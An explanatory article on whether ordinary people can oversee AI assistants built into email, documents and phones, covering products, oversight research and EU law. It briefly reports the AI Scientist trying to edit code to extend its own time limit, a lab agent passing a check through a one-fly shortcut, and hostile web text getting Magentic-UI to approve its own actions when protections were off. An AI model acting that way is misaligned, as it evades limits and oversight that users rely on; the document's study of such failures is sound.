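# Can users supervise an AI assistant built into their email, documents and phone?

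## What an assistant built into everyday software does, and what supervising it takes

An embedded assistant is an AI system that works inside ordinary software, such as an email program, a document editor or a phone's operating system, instead of in a window of its own. Google puts its assistant, Gemini, into Gmail, Google Docs and Android phones. Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and Apple's Siri works across the iPhone. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched Dots. These personal assistants each have their own place in an app but can access the mail, calendars, files and shopping accounts that the user connects.

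Many of these assistants began by writing text for someone to read. They now also archive messages, edit files, send mail and buy things, so a mistake can take effect before anyone sees it. Oversight here means supervising an assistant so that someone notices its errors and corrects them in time. How much of this an ordinary user can do depends a good deal on how the assistant works and what starts it.

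### How a request becomes a series of actions

An assistant of this kind has a language model, access to the user's accounts, tools that act on those accounts, and one or more triggers that start the work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh describe the same arrangement in two parts, a model that turns a goal into a plan and an "action layer" that carries the plan out.

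Suppose a user types "tidy my inbox, update the shared budget and tell the team." The software sends the model the request, a list of available tools (search mail, archive a message, edit a cell, post to a channel) and whatever it has stored about the user. The model outputs a single next step, such as a search for messages with invoices attached. Ordinary program code runs the search under the user's login and adds the results to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the model produces a closing report. Where no dedicated tool exists, some agents work through the screen. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, describe a loop in which one model reads the state of the screen, a language model generates a command, and a controller imitates a person's mouse and keyboard.

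A system that takes a goal, plans steps and carries them out in this way is an agent. The user of an old-fashioned mail filter writes the rule, but a model told to "tidy" has to decide what counts as clutter, which of two invoices is current and how much the team needs to hear. Passi and Singh describe this as delegating discretion as well as action. They call the difference between what the user asks for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. Errors can arise when the agent turns the goal into a plan or when it carries out the plan. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments ran past a time limit during testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have tried to make the experiments faster.

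The same thing happens with routine email. A supplier sends an invoice for $4,800 and, a day later, a corrected one for $4,300. The model treats the second message as a duplicate, so the assistant archives it, enters $4,800 in the budget and tells the team the budget is up to date. Every tool worked, but the assistant made a silent error, which is a mistake that produces no warning and looks like a correct result.

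What starts an assistant matters as much as the tools it can use. The simplest trigger is a typed request, but a schedule or an outside event can also start it with nobody at the keyboard. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe automations that start when something changes in a connected app. For example, ChatGPT can prepare a summary when new information arrives in a channel the user has asked it to follow.

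An assistant can do three kinds of work, and each needs different supervision. It can summarise or suggest, in which case nothing changes until the user acts, although a summary that leaves out the corrected invoice can still mislead. It can act on request, in which case the user knows that work is under way and has some idea of what the result should look like. Or it can act unprompted in the background, in which case the user may not know there is anything to check. In the inbox job, for example, the assistant could list the messages it would archive, archive them when told to, or archive them every night.

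### What the products do in late 2026

The most familiar uses of Gemini and Copilot in email are summarising and suggesting, such as condensing a long thread or drafting a reply for the user to read and send. Siri has long acted on spoken requests, such as sending a message or setting a reminder. In late October 2026 OpenAI let users connect iCloud Mail and Calendar to ChatGPT and use it to find messages, catch up on an inbox and update events. According to a news item carried alongside MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026), the mail connection also lets ChatGPT manage messages and drafts and send email.

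OpenAI's dots, launched on 29 September 2026, work further in the background. *Introducing dots* presents them as "always-on agents". *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that every dot runs on a separate computer in the cloud, where it can browse the web, and that users can link it to over 4,000 apps. A dot can keep working across those apps when the user is not talking to it, and when it has no task it looks for one. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the dot does this by reading the connected apps with read-only tools, which can look at data but not change it. OpenAI calls this proactive research. One early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. The tester's dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once the tester approved.

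The household examples follow the same pattern. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, a dot might find that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request after the user agrees. In both cases the dot searches unprompted but waits for a person's approval before taking the consequential step. What a dot does without approval depends partly on settings. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users give dots goals, define what they may do on their own, and set preferences through "Custom Rules", and that a separate check takes place before a dot acts. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that the December update also added a view where users can monitor, stop or redirect background tasks.

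Meta's Muse, which came out three weeks before Dots, does similar things. It remembers details that a person mentioned only once and makes suggestions unprompted. In Meta's (2026) example of a dinner party, Muse turns a saved recipe video into a grocery list, suggests a menu, accounts for the guests' dietary restrictions and then sends the invitations. Users can tell it to forget specific things it has learned, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Gear Live (2026) reports that Muse asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending mail or buying something, and keeps an audit trail of what it did. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can let Muse read a service without letting it change anything there, and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. The article also describes Sentinel, a second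 AI system that allows an action, blocks it or refers it to the user.

Default settings determine who gets these features without seeking them out. An individual has to create a dot and connect apps to it. On ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, Dots were off by default in September. OpenAI's December announcement describes them as enabled by default there, while Ortiz dates the switch to 13 January, after a free trial period. Whichever date is right, Dots become available in the workplace without an administrator doing anything.

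Some defaults matter much less than others. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a test feature that suggests the user's next message, and it is on by default for eligible users. The user has to press a key to accept a suggestion and then send it separately, so an unwanted suggestion takes only a glance to dismiss. A default that lets an assistant change files or send messages would need far more attention, so users can't judge how much supervision a feature needs just from knowing that it is on by default.

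Nearly all of this information comes from the assistants' makers or from reporters repeating the makers' claims at launch. It is good evidence of which controls exist, but we can learn little from it about whether anyone uses them well.

### Four conditions of oversight

Passi and Singh argue that a person can oversee an agent only if they know enough about the system, observe enough of its actions, have meaningful control over it, and intervene in time when it fails. The two invoices show what each condition would require of the inbox's owner.

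Knowledge means a realistic picture of what the assistant can do and how it tends to fail. The user would have to know that the assistant may archive things when asked to "tidy", and that it sometimes mistakes a corrected invoice for a duplicate. Most people would probably discover the invoice problem only after losing an invoice to it.

Observation is hard because an accurate report can omit the details that would reveal a mistake. "46 messages archived, budget updated, team informed" would be accurate, but to catch the error the user needs to see that the supplier's correction is among the 46 archived messages, and which message the $4,800 came from.

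Control lets the user set limits on the assistant's work. For example, the user can let it label mail but not archive it, or have it enter budget changes only as suggestions and hold any message to the team for approval. Muse's separate read and write permissions and OpenAI's Custom Rules are such controls. They help to the extent that the user correctly guessed what might go wrong, and a rule against deleting mail would not have helped here.

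Intervention means stopping, correcting or reversing the work before the damage spreads, and the time available for this differs for each part of the inbox job. The user can still restore the archived message next week. They can correct the budget figure at any point, but the correction helps much less after a colleague has used the wrong figure to make a spending decision. The message to the team takes effect as soon as people read it.

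Intervention depends on the other three conditions, which is central to Passi and Singh's criticism of current products. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. In the agent systems they observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention, and sometimes control, and less into knowledge and observation. Part of their explanation is that a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent did. They quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an earlier agent in ChatGPT, which told users "you're always in control". The help page for that product, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, lists confirmations and a mode that requires the user to watch on certain sites, then warns that these measures do not eliminate all risks and that monitoring the agent remains important. *Introducing dots* has a section headed with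 the same assurance of control. The new activity view for Dots does at least address observation, a condition Passi and Singh find builders neglecting.

Their own evidence comes from fieldwork in a different setting, a computational biology laboratory where researchers test coding agents on routine analysis. In one test, an agent had to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, and the result passed because that fly's speeds happened to be close to the average. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went back over the agent's steps. They were experts whose task was to check, while office workers have less time and aren't assigned to check. But people know their own inboxes, and they need no training to see that a budget figure is wrong once the corrected invoice is in front of them. The four conditions transfer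 well as a list of what a user needs, but laboratory fieldwork can't establish how hard each one is to meet in everyday software.

Shome and colleagues studied people closer to the ordinary user, watching 31 participants attempt tasks with Operator and Manus, two agents sold to the general public. The tasks were deliberately simple, the agents generally completed them, and the participants were generally impressed. But the agents' abilities did not match what participants expected, and the agents communicated so much that it was overwhelming. The mismatch is a problem of knowledge, and the overload is a problem of observation. Both arose even though participants were sitting in front of the agent and had just given it the task, two advantages that users lack when an assistant starts work on its own.

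### Terms for what goes wrong, and for the remedies

A user can have everything the four conditions require and still not use it. Researchers who study cockpits and other automated workplaces call one way this happens automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its errors warrant and so missing its failures. A typical case is the user who opened the archive folder after each of the first ten tidy-ups, found nothing wrong and never opened it again. Passi and Singh expect this to get worse as agents improve, because people have little reason to check a system that is nearly always right. Experiments on monitoring can test that expectation.

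Automation bias is following an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong, or failing to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a user might read a supplier's correction but leave the incorrect $4,800 in the budget because the assistant put it there.

A mode is a state of a system that determines what it will do, including how it responds to a given command. For example, when told to "sort out the invoices", an assistant with read-only access produces a list, while one that also has permission to write alters the budget. Mode awareness is knowing which mode a system is in, what it will do next and why. This is somewhat harder to maintain when the assistant reads in the background at one moment and acts under the user's rules at another.

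Designers have a handful of remedies, several of which have already appeared in the products above:

- A confirmation is a request that the user approve an action before the assistant takes it. Too many of them bring on approval fatigue, a decline in attention. Meta's executives told Axios that they worried about reflexive approval, which is why Muse lets lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has authorised them before.
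- A visibility cue is a light, icon, label, sound or live view that shows the assistant is active or has produced something.
- An action log is a stored record of what an assistant read, changed or sent. A trace is narrower: the step-by-step account of its work that an agent shows the user.
- Undo reverses an action afterwards, where the action allows it. Restoring an archived message is easy, and recalling a message that colleagues have read is not.
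- Automatic review hands the approval to a second AI system, which allows or blocks each action in place of the user.

People who build and study these assistants hold three views on how much such remedies can achieve. Some think ordinary users can supervise an embedded assistant if its designers show them what it is doing and give them workable ways to limit, stop and undo its actions. Others think users lack the time, information and authority to be the main safeguard, so the companies that build and deploy assistants must carry most of the responsibility. A third group thinks software should do the routine checking, because it can examine every action faster and more consistently than any person can.

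## The view that good design lets users supervise

People who hold this view mostly study how humans and computers work together, and when supervision fails they blame the interface before the user. Their best-known argument is about aeroplanes, and comes from a paper that the cognitive scientist Donald Norman wrote for a Royal Society meeting and published in 1990. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) blamed accidents in cockpits and factories on poor feedback, while many people at the time blamed too much automation. He argued that the equipment worked well in normal conditions but gave its operators too little information about how the job was going.

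### The autopilot and the talking co-pilot

In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it could correct no further. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. On another flight a fuel leak unbalanced the aircraft, and again the autopilot compensated. This crew found out in time because the flight engineer saw an odd fuel reading and mentioned it.

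Norman asks the reader to imagine a captain handing control either to the autopilot or to a first officer who flies by hand. To the captain, both are automation. A first officer who had to keep turning the wheel would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and somebody would look into it, but the autopilot gives the captain no such warning.

Another of Norman's cases involves no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed while landing on Cape Cod, and the first officer had not realised that the captain was incapacitated. The captain had not answered a warning that the approach was too low, but this captain hardly ever answered. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains feigned subtle incapacitation, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. If a silent person causes much the same trouble as a silent machine, Norman has good reason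 to think that the problem is silence rather than automation.

Putting information in view is not enough, because people can miss it. The autopilot turned the control wheel as it compensated for the fuel leak, and any of the crew could have seen it. Norman took part in an informal re-run of the incident in a NASA simulator, where the flight engineer missed the wheel's position despite having read the original report. Norman wanted equipment that comments on a problem as it develops, much as a colleague would. More alarms would not have helped, because cockpits already had too many. But no one knew how to build the equipment he wanted. It would have to monitor its own monitoring and recognise faults that no programmer had foreseen, so Norman concluded that automation was "not powerful enough".

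Language models have removed part of that obstacle. An assistant can now write "the supplier's second invoice is $500 lower, so I have kept both" even if nobody programmed it to check for that. But while the first officer in Norman's story can feel the plane pulling, the assistant in the inbox example mistook the corrected invoice for a duplicate, so it had nothing odd to report. To catch errors of that kind, users need an interface that shows the underlying facts, such as the two amounts side by side, whether or not the model has noticed a problem.

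### When to act, when to ask

An email program that commented on everything would soon be unbearable. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, sets out a rule for when an assistant should act, ask the user or do nothing. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can start the next step. Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, a system that ran on top of Microsoft Outlook and offered to schedule meetings.

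When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It used a text classifier that Horvitz's team had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. When it could not identify a day and time, it showed the most relevant week instead of guessing. It also waited before offering help, with a longer delay for longer messages, based on Horvitz's measurements of how long several users read before turning to the calendar.

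The rule starts from four outcomes: the assistant acts or doesn't, and the user wanted the action or didn't. Each outcome has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, then:

- expected value of acting = *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)
- expected value of doing nothing = *p* × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(nothing, unwanted)

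The assistant should act when the first value is higher. To find the point where they are equal, call the loss from an unwanted action the harm, which is u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Call the gain from a wanted action the benefit, which is u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted). The two expected values match when *p* × benefit = (1 − *p*) × harm, which gives:

threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

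Asking the user is a third option, with one utility if the user wants the action and another if they don't. It is usually a little worse than doing the right thing at once and much better than doing the wrong thing. So asking is usually best when the probability that the user wants the action falls in a middle range. Doing nothing is best below that range, and acting is best above it.

Suppose an email assistant is deciding whether to clear the supplier's second message out of the inbox. It could archive the message, which is easy to undo, or delete it permanently. These utilities are made up but plausible:

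| | User wants it cleared | User wants to keep it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Ask | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Archive | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Delete permanently | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If the assistant could not ask the user, the threshold for archiving would be 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2), or 50%. The harm from a wrong deletion is 1.0, so the threshold for deleting would be 1.0 ÷ (1.0 + 0.2), or about 83%.

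If the assistant can also ask, a needless question is 0.05 worse than doing nothing and a useful one is 0.15 better. Asking therefore becomes worthwhile at a confidence of 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.15), or 25%. Archiving beats asking only above 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.05), or 75%. For deletion, the threshold is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05), or 95%. An assistant that is 80% sure should therefore archive the message without asking but ask before deleting it.

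The thresholds also depend on the user's circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, so the threshold rises. It falls when the user is rushed, because they lose more if the assistant fails to help. LookOut let users set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves. Few people would want to enter a threshold as a number, but a rule such as "always ask before deleting" has a similar effect.

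The formula's weakness is that it relies on *p*, which the assistant can estimate wrongly. An assistant that is wrongly 97% sure the corrected invoice is a duplicate will follow the formula and delete it without telling the user. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's comparison to agents built on language models and adds a protection that doesn't depend on the estimate. It requires the user's permission, however large the expected benefit. An agent that doesn't know whether it has permission may ask for it but may not act.

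Researchers are still improving how agents choose which questions to ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have an agent weigh what it expects to gain from an answer against the burden of the question. In four domains, including flight booking and online shopping, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) instead limits how often the agent can interrupt. With three GPT models, this approach scored 3.0 to 4.2 points higher than an adapted version of Dong and colleagues' method, while placing the same expected demand on the user's attention. Both approaches still depend on users reading the questions before they answer.

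### Magentic-UI and its controls

In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a working agent, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, handles files and runs code. Microsoft Research stated the aim in its announcement, *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* (2025): "Humans should not have to constantly watch the agent." Instead, the design gives the user something to do before, during and after the agent's work.

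If an employee wants a seat on tomorrow's shuttle to the office, the agent first proposes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The employee can rewrite a step, for example to give the right booking link, and the agent doesn't start until they accept the plan. A plan written as computer code would give the agent more flexibility, but fewer users could check it.

While the agent works, its browser stays visible beside a list of its actions. The employee can pause the agent, choose a different seat with their mouse, and then give back control of the browser. The agent can also ask for help, but it is instructed to try other ways of finishing the task first.

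The approval system, which the designers call action guards, sorts actions by whether they can be undone, using labels that developers assign to each type of action in advance. The agent must ask before uploading a file, which is labelled always irreversible, but it can scroll without asking because scrolling is labelled never irreversible. Clicking a button could open a menu or place an order, so a separate language model judges whether each click needs approval. Users can also require approval for every action. Sorting actions this way is a cruder version of Horvitz's rule, with categories in place of calculated utilities, but it makes the same distinction between archiving and deleting.

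At the end, the employee gets an answer and can check it by opening the actions and screenshots behind each step or by asking a follow-up question.

The main measured result comes from a test by Mozannar and colleagues in which a second language model played the user. They gave the agent 162 questions that required web research and work with files, and gave the simulated user hints drawn from human-written solutions. The agent answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with this help, although it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. The models date from 2024, and agents now score far higher. The gain suggests that a little well-timed help can improve results substantially, but the simulated user read every plan without its attention lapsing and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks.

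The team also watched 12 people, all somewhat familiar with AI agents, use the system for an hour each. Many edited the plan before work began, usually to add a personal preference, and several found this easy. This is encouraging for joint planning, at least among people who know the technology and have just made a request. The designers say two problems remain. Long plans take too much effort to edit, and the agent sometimes does more within a step than the step describes.

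An approval button is useful only if the agent can't use it itself. In a security test, none of 24 staged attacks succeeded against the normal version of the agent, which had its protections on and ran in an isolated environment without the user's logins. When the team switched the protections off, hostile text on a web page could get the agent to log in to its own control panel and approve its own actions.

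The successor described in Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* (2026) keeps the visible browser and the approvals, and still lets users take over. But it plans one step at a time, and its designers adjusted the approval triggers so they no longer block useful work such as filling in forms. Both changes make the agent smoother to use, though step-by-step planning leaves less for the user to agree to in advance.

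This design is harder to apply to assistants that start work on their own. When an assistant tidies an inbox at three in the morning, the user isn't there to edit its plan or take over the browser. Approvals and the final check still work, so supervision would depend mostly on them.

### High automation with high control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that designers should often aim for both high automation and high human control, which he treats as two separate axes. A common objection is that users must give up control as an assistant does more. Shneiderman thinks this mistake comes from an influential scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. Its ten levels run from a human who decides everything to a computer that acts and ignores the human, so on that scale more automation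 always means less control.

His everyday example is a phone camera, which sets the focus and exposure and compensates for a shaky hand but shows the user the picture before they take it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can correct it by touching the screen. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers left a flight-control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Human control can also be excessive, a risk that the review *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) also takes from his framework. If an assistant asked the user about each of 46 messages before archiving it, the user would still be doing most of the work.

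Shneiderman recommends a continuous display of what the user is working on, small steps that are quick to reverse, feedback on each action, and a report when the task is done. He rejects the idea of computers as teammates, whereas Norman wanted something close to a talkative crew member. An email assistant could follow Shneiderman's advice by clearly listing its changes, with an undo button beside each, and also follow Norman's by mentioning an unusual invoice.

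A camera is easier to supervise than an email assistant, though, because its user can see at a glance whether the whole result is right, and a user can't check 46 archived messages that way. Shneiderman himself says that complex tasks in changing settings are still at the research frontier, and he concedes that people find it hard to stay vigilant when they have less to do.

### What has to be true of users

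For this view to be right, people must notice the feedback when something has gone wrong and then use the controls. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people who checked Magentic-UI's work missed small errors that mattered. People may also notice a problem and not act on it. One participant in the 2025 study saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site and decided to trust it anyway.

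Norman has since become more doubtful about supervision. In a talk on self-driving cars, *The Human Side of Automation* (Norman, 2014), he argued that even highly trained people cannot monitor a system for long periods and then take over quickly. He still proposed a design solution, "collaboration, not supervision", in which the person makes high-level decisions throughout. That suits a driver who is in the car anyway, but someone who hands over their inbox usually does so to stop making decisions about it.

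Defenders of the view can blame each failure on the particular interface, and sometimes they will be right. But if they can always blame the interface, no result could count against their view. A fair test would give ordinary users the best interface available, let the assistant work correctly for several weeks, then plant errors like the misfiled invoice and count how many of them users correct in time.

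## The view that users cannot be the main safeguard

Critics of that view expect many users to fail such a test however good the interface is. They think supervision demands a kind of attention that people can't sustain, and that people who hand over work gradually lose the knowledge they need to check it. So they would rely mainly on protections that companies provide, with users' checks as a backup.

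### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic version of the argument comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and cockpits. In Bainbridge's account, designers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, but leave those same operators every task they couldn't work out how to automate. The most important of these tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

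Experiments have found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Industrial plants therefore need alarms, but someone must still notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators also have trouble judging what they see. A plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator's judgement is a poor basis for overruling it. Bainbridge called the job "an impossible task".

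Taking over is no easier, because manual skill and knowledge of how the plant behaves both fade without practice. Bainbridge worried that the operators of the time were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which their successors would never acquire. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. In manually run plants, they would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way, and usually faces an unusual fault. The better the automation, the less practice its operators get, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

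Of these problems, the loss of everyday knowledge applies best to email. People who read their own mail know, without trying, that the supplier sent two invoices. After a few months of nightly tidying by an assistant, they may not, and they would have to piece it together from what the assistant reports. They usually have time to do that, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. The other problems apply less, because nobody watches an inbox assistant for half an hour waiting for a mistake, and restoring an archived message takes no special skill.

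### The fly laboratory

Passi and Singh make a similar argument about AI agents. Besides the case of the single fly that stood in for a group, their fieldwork includes a case that shows both an expert supervising well and where good supervision can fail.

The agent's task was to label each moment of a fly's walk as "stance", when the leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, first looked at a plot of the two front legs. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, the analysis has gone wrong. A second plot showed the leg's speed, with a line marking the cutoff between stance and swing. Ryo knew what a correct result looked like, and the plots made it easy to see.

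Ryo also described an error that these plots can hide. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting for this, every label is off by one video frame, but the code still runs and the legs still appear to alternate. Like the misfiled invoice, this is a silent error, and even a well-chosen display may not reveal it.

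Reading the full record is often impractical. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

The alternative is to give the agent better instructions beforehand, and the laboratory team debated how detailed these should be. A sparse prompt let the agent choose its own method, while a full one supplied intermediate steps, file conventions and helper code. The project's supervisor worried that a full prompt would "smuggle a solution" into what was meant to be a test of the agent. Ordinary users face a similar problem, because writing enough rules to prevent errors like the misfiled invoice would mean doing much of the thinking they wanted to delegate.

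Passi and Singh therefore divide the work of oversight between builders and deployers, the organisations that bring agents into a workplace. They recommend that builders let users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. In the inbox example, clicking on $4,800 would open the supplier's first message. They also recommend that builders explain what each setting changes and adjust the amount of detail to the user. An expert on a high-stakes task may need the full record, while a novice may do better with automated alerts and a simplified summary.

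Deployers should insist on access to incident records and the right to an independent review before they adopt an agent. They should decide who can stop it or revoke its passwords, and give those people enough time and training. Teams and organisations should review agents' work too, so that catching errors doesn't depend on one person. For instance, the finance team might check an agent's changes to a shared budget.

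These proposals are sensible, though Passi and Singh don't report a trial of them. Half of them also depend on an employer. Someone who connects an assistant to a private email account has no finance team or incident procedure, so either the builder supplies the protection or the user manages without it.

### Does supervising make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further than Bainbridge and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent for a task gets less practice at it, and must also follow a fast stream of plans, tool calls and requests for approval. Under that load people fall back on quick judgements, and eventually they know too little about the work to question it.

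Some of the evidence comes from programmers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes shortcuts that experienced developers use to cope with supervising software agents, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. An office worker who reads "budget updated" and doesn't check the budget is taking the same kind of shortcut.

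Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Companies often train and evaluate their systems on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and the company counts each approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval more likely.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for lasting damage is thin. This position paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment. It describes the evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people using language models as "initial", and that evidence comes from essay writing. The programmers' accounts of boredom and fatigue don't show how many errors they missed. Nobody has yet shown the feedback loop operating in a product. Passi co-wrote both this paper and *The Oversight Fallacy*, so their agreement is not independent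 confirmation.

Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a longer plan is under way. They also address the objection that better tools will solve the problem, arguing that tools are necessary but not sufficient because users rarely study explanations in detail, explanations can be wrong, and no screen design relieves a reviewer's fatigue.

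So their remedies cover both software and working conditions. Reviewers might have to record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so it can't sway them. The agent could finish a set of related changes and present them for one review. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate reviewers, and have people regularly do the task without AI.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors, called canaries, in an agent's output. A reviewer who misses several may need a break or more training. Bainbridge had warned against a similar practice, because operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate. Canaries can avoid part of that problem if reviewers know about them and the software removes them before they do harm. But this makes more sense for a paid reviewer than for someone reading family email. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge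 that measuring how carefully people review is a form of surveillance, which is a drawback even at work.

### Who takes the blame

The case against relying on users is partly about fairness. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

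One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they switched off the backup pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but the control room's instruments had given them a false picture, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged equipment where the accident began.

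Another case is closer to supervising an AI system. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was likely not at fault and said the safety driver, who had been looking down, might be charged.

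Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability. The operator is not always blamed. The Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, but investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known. Elish also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. Still, office workers could easily be blamed for an assistant's mistakes. If an assistant sends the team a wrong budget figure from an employee's account, colleagues will probably blame the employee, especially if a log shows that they clicked "approve".

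Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules can entrench this problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. People often can't do the checking that the policies require. And because the policies assume they can, an agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that a person will catch its mistakes. The requirement makes the algorithm look safe, and when the algorithm fails, the vendor and the agency can blame the operator. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review.

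Green's evidence concerns officials making decisions about other people, where mistakes can do far more damage than a misfiled email. But a software company could use the same reasoning to justify releasing an assistant that makes frequent errors, on the grounds that the user is supposed to check its work.

### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the output automatically or too much, which is called automation bias. This is a modest demand, since people can know about a bias and still act on it. The article does not set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors.

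It applies only to high-risk systems and has not yet taken effect. The law's amended *Article 113* sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. According to the National Law Review, the listed uses include AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and their original start date was 2 August 2026.

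An assistant that sorts mail, edits documents or orders groceries would normally belong to neither group, so Article 14 would not cover it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the dates, also narrows one of the ways a system can count as high-risk. According to its introduction, a system intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience does not perform a safety function. But a tool sold for screening job applicants could still be high-risk because of its intended use, even if it worked inside an ordinary email program.

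### When people supervise well

People do sometimes catch automated errors. Green discusses Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use an algorithm's risk scores when deciding which reports to investigate. Some of the scores were wrong, and staff overrode many of those because they could compare them with other information about each family. The owner of an inbox often has such information too, and more time to use it than a pilot in a dive.

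Defenders of good design can also use some of the critics' best cases to support their own view. The operators at Three Mile Island had no direct reading of the water level, and Norman would have blamed the control room too. Mitchell and colleagues criticize current approaches, and many of the remedies they propose are improvements to the interface. Green leaves open how far better design could help.

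To show that users cannot be the main safeguard, critics need evidence that people keep missing consequential errors even when the interface shows them the relevant facts and they have the time and authority to act. Accidents involving poor displays are not enough. If people kept missing errors under those better conditions, that would be strong evidence against relying on users, particularly if they were checking their own mail and files.

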